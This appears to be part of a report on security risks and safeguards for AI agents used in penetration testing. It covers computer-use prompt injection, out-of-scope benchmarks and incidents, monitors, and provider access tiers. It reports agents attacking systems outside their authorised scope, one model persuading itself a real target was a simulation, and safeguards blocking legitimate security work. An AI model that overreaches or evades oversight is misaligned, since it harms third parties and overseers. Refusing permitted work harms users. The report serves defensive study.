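*A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, Microsoft, July 2025) describes seven classes of risk, with Operator as the main example. One is that the page can change between the agent's screenshot and its click. The moving pop-up in OSWorld 2.0 was a harmless case of this, but an attacker could time such a change deliberately. Another is that text inside an image reaches the model as pixels, so a filter that checks only the page's text will miss it. Giving a text-only agent screenshots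 therefore adds an input that its existing filters may not cover. The researchers also got agents to skip asking the user to confirm a risky action.

Both studies tested models that are long out of date. In April 2026, Anthropic said that Opus 4.7 resisted prompt injection better than Opus 4.6, but gave no figure in its announcement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October safety report on two newer models, covers prompt injection separately from obeying restrictions.

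OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra gives a broader measure. The company chose computer-use tasks that tend to provoke misbehaviour and counted how often each model caused a bad outcome. The rate was 2.4% for Astra, 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1, 11.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An automatic reviewer that checks the agent's actions cut Sol's rate to 4.3% and Astra's to 1.8%, so adding the reviewer to Sol reduced bad outcomes almost as much as replacing Sol with Astra.

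This is OpenAI's own benchmark, and it doesn't isolate misleading text, so its result can't be compared with the 66% to 74% from 2025. Even a 2.4% rate would matter in a long test. An agent that faced 30 tasks this difficult would have about a 52% chance of at least one bad outcome, assuming the errors were independent. Most pages on an ordinary site are much less difficult.

### Staying within the agreed scope

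ARTEMIS's false positives would have wasted some of the network owner's time, but an agent that attacks the wrong system harms someone who never agreed to a test. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on an assigned task.

OpenAI then built a test based on the incident. As Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, explains, the model gets a difficult assignment in an environment where the supporting services are deliberately easy to break into. Attacking any of those services counts as leaving the authorised scope. OpenAI has published two pairs of results:

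| Model | Went out of scope | Published |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.2% | September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0% | September 2026 |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 5.51% | November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 0.07% | November 2026 |

The September pair ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, and the November pair ran without safety instructions. With those instructions added, GPT-6 Cyber's observed rate fell to zero. The two Cyber models are versions of Sol and Astra for approved security researchers. Oddly, GPT-5.6-Cyber did much better than Sol, the model it was built on. Extra training might explain this, or OpenAI might have changed the test, so the safest comparisons are within each pair.

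A score of zero is stronger evidence when it comes from more runs. If a model never leaves the scope in *n* independent runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true rate of doing so is about 3/*n*, which is 3% for 100 runs and 0.3% for 1,000. This limit applies only to situations like those in the test.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the opposite ranking in a different test. Its paper *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra took unauthorised attack actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. A supply-chain attack reaches a target through software or a supplier it relies on. AISI used language models to simulate the whole environment and switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests.

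Both results can be correct. OpenAI's test resembles an incident the company had studied closely, and a developer can fix one kind of overreach while leaving another. The AISI result is good evidence that Astra's zero in OpenAI's test doesn't hold for every kind of security task. It is weaker evidence of how often Astra would overreach on a real network, since a model may behave differently if it suspects it is in a simulation.

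Real incidents suggest that an agent's suspicion that it is in a simulation is only part of the problem. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models gaining unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. According to SecurityBrief, Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached live systems and carried on, while Mythos 5 persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped after concluding that the system was real.

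Anthropic later edited the record of the Mythos 5 run to make it clearer that the setting was real, and the model still attacked. The company called the models' actions misaligned but noted that the models never stopped trying to solve the exercise they had been given. This only partly reassures a penetration tester, because an agent that pursues its assigned goal through someone else's server has still broken the agreement.

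AISI's *Incident Report* discloses an incident of its own. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents working on a security challenge acted without permission against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs (8%). Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 recorded actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI had disabled some safeguards and given the agents internet access, and according to Out-Law, it hadn't told them explicitly what they were forbidden to do online. A professional test would normally have written rules, so 8% is probably too high an estimate for one.

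OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) advises testers to specify which systems and actions they authorise, enforce those limits through the agent's permissions, and keep the agent away from production systems and the open internet. That last step is hard to follow when the target is a live website. The nearest equivalent is a network rule that lets the agent reach only the agreed addresses.

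A computer-use agent especially needs such a rule. Many sites send visitors to another company's servers to log in or pay, and a screenshot of the page area doesn't include the browser's address bar. An agent could leave the authorised site with one click and see nothing unusual.

### Deciding whether an action is safe

An agent can also do damage inside the agreed scope, for example by deleting customers' orders while checking whether it has permission to. XBOW asked models to judge whether scripts were safe to run against a site, using cases that its staff had labelled by hand. The staff had deliberately included many borderline cases. Ziegler reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, judged 90.1% of the cases correctly, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6 and 77.8% for Mythos Preview.

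XBOW had tuned its prompts for Haiku, so that model's lead may come from the prompts. Comparing Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 is fairer, and Mythos Preview was better at finding weaknesses but slightly worse at judging safety. Ziegler reviewed Mythos Preview's reasoning and found it often defensible. Some scripts followed the wording of the rules but not their intent, and Mythos Preview judged by the wording while Opus 4.6 judged by the intent. More precise rules might narrow the gap.

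None of these figures is the chance that an agent will damage a site. Most commands in a real test are nowhere near the line, and accuracy combines two different mistakes: approving an unsafe script and blocking a safe one. If an agent proposes *N* scripts, a share *r* of them are unsafe and the checker wrongly approves a share *m* of those, the expected number of unsafe scripts that run is

*Nrm*

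If 1% of 1,000 scripts are unsafe and the checker misses 20% of those, two unsafe scripts would run. A checker with the same overall accuracy could have a much lower miss rate *m* and block more safe scripts instead. That would slow the test, but the site's owner would probably prefer it.

Clicks are harder to check than scripts because a reviewer can read a script before it runs but can't tell from a click's position what it will do. Chen, Liu and colleagues similarly note that a click carries little meaning in itself but can confirm a destructive operation. The reviewer would also need to see the page, and it could misread a dustbin icon just as the agent did. Selecting controls by name through the accessibility tree would make an agent's actions easier to review, at least on well-labelled sites.

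### What the providers block

A security tester can't assume that a leading model will carry out security tests. In April 2026, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with safeguards that block high-risk security requests, and opened a Cyber Verification Program for professionals who needed fewer restrictions. In June, it set up Claude Fable 5 so that when a classifier detects a security request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 without the security restrictions, and Anthropic at first gave it only to selected organisations.

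OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September with similar limits. At launch it would review code for weaknesses and help fix them, but it refused more advanced work, such as writing a proof that a weakness is exploitable. OpenAI also monitors Astra for unauthorised actions. If the monitor interrupts a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. A task running through the API stops, so an automated test left running that way overnight could end before it is finished.

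Both companies have since expanded their access programmes. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers in October, starting with Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August.

| Access | Who can apply | Main security uses |
|---|---|---|
| Public Claude models | No application | Reviewing code, fixing known problems, sorting alerts |
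| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Confirming weaknesses, analysing malware, responding to incidents |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration tests |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical infrastructure |
| Public GPT-6 Astra (at launch) | No application | Reviewing code and fixing weaknesses |
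| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Finding weaknesses, checking fixes, responding to incidents |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations | Proving weaknesses, authorised security testing |

In November, OpenAI began giving more organisations and individual researchers access to Astra through Daybreak Blue. It released GPT-6 Cyber first to a small group of Daybreak Red customers and planned to extend access to the rest of that tier within weeks. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set.

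The choice of tier greatly affects how often OpenAI's models complete requests for advanced security work, such as getting around a log-in. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with the public safeguards and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% through Daybreak Red. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around the model, so the small gain means nearly all of Sol's refusals on these requests came from the model's own training. Astra may behave differently in Daybreak Blue, because OpenAI planned for it to cover proofs of weaknesses.

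### What verification asks of a tester

Anthropic's rules are most demanding for penetration testing for clients. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Defense Access takes about two days to approve. Red Team Access has a two-week target but currently takes longer. The applicant must have background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. A testing firm also needs evidence such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a published weakness. A small firm with neither can still apply if it has at least two certified testers, a registration at least a year old and proof of recent work.

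These tiers cover work on the applicant's own systems and independent bug hunting. A firm needs a second approval to test a client's site. This approval is usually for a managed service, in which the firm's staff operate the model and review everything the client receives. Products that let customers direct the model aren't eligible yet. Anthropic warns that approved users may still be wrongly blocked.

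### Arguments over the restrictions

The providers' main argument is that security work is dual-use. An attacker would take the same steps that prove a weakness to a site's owner, and providers can seldom tell from a request who is making it. The models are also capable of such attacks, as the Astra models showed on AISI's hardest test network. Anthropic adds that criminals have a strong financial motive to get around its protections, so a narrow filter might not stop them. The out-of-scope incidents are another reason for monitoring, because the users in those cases had no harmful intent.

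Testers complain mostly that safeguards stop them in the middle of harmless work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders face high refusal rates across the leading models. KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026), from a German site for IT professionals, describes a developer who asked Claude Code to look for simple weaknesses in his own project. Claude Code found one that took a single line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He finished with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model hosted in the EU.

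Anthropic's usage policy allows people to test systems they own, but KIberblick argues that a filter can't detect who owns the project. The article also cites the FBI's statement that attackers prefer models without such protections. If that's right, the restrictions hinder defenders more than they hinder some attackers, although they still keep criminals away from the most capable models.

van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, a German IT specialist's account, describes Opus 5.5 stopping in the middle of a session and Opus 4.8 taking over. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, as well as the user's request. For web testing this suggests an awkward possibility: an alarming error message or a security notice on the target site might trigger a block by itself.

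Data retention is another objection. Anthropic generally requires programme members to let it keep their data, which for a tester could include a list of unfixed weaknesses in a client's product. Anthropic says it needs the data to detect attacks spread over many requests. When it introduced a similar rule for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it promised to delete almost all the data after 30 days, log all human access to it, and not train models on it. Some organisations have an exemption for internal work.

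These accounts don't show how often legitimate testers are blocked. The blog post by the developer who switched to GLM 5.3 drew more than 500 votes on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, so the frustration is evidently common, but votes don't measure how often blocking happens. Anthropic reports that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that figure covers all users, most of whom never do security work. If security work made up 4% of sessions, the safeguards could interrupt every one of them and the overall rate could still be below 5%.

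### Scores with and without safeguards

Safeguards also complicate benchmark scores, because the same underlying model can score very differently under different safeguards. On Anthropic's security tests, Fable 5 made no progress when the classifiers blocked its answers. Under Fable 5's usual settings, Opus 4.8 would have answered the blocked requests, so the score would partly reflect the older model's ability. Mythos 5 would show what the underlying model can do without the restrictions. The AI Security Institute's network results were also for unrestricted models.

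Suppose that the full model solves 60% of a benchmark's challenges and the fallback model solves 30%. If the safeguards hand over 80% of the challenges at the start, and these are no harder than the rest, the expected score is

0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30% = 36%

A reader who saw only the 36% would badly underestimate the full model. Reports of a score therefore need to include the access tier and whether another model answered any of the requests.

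Classifier blocks would also affect a rerun of HackWorld. Researchers using a public 2026 model might attribute a low score to poor planning or visual understanding when a classifier had stopped the work. With approved access, they could avoid most of these blocks, but they would still need to count refusals separately from failures.
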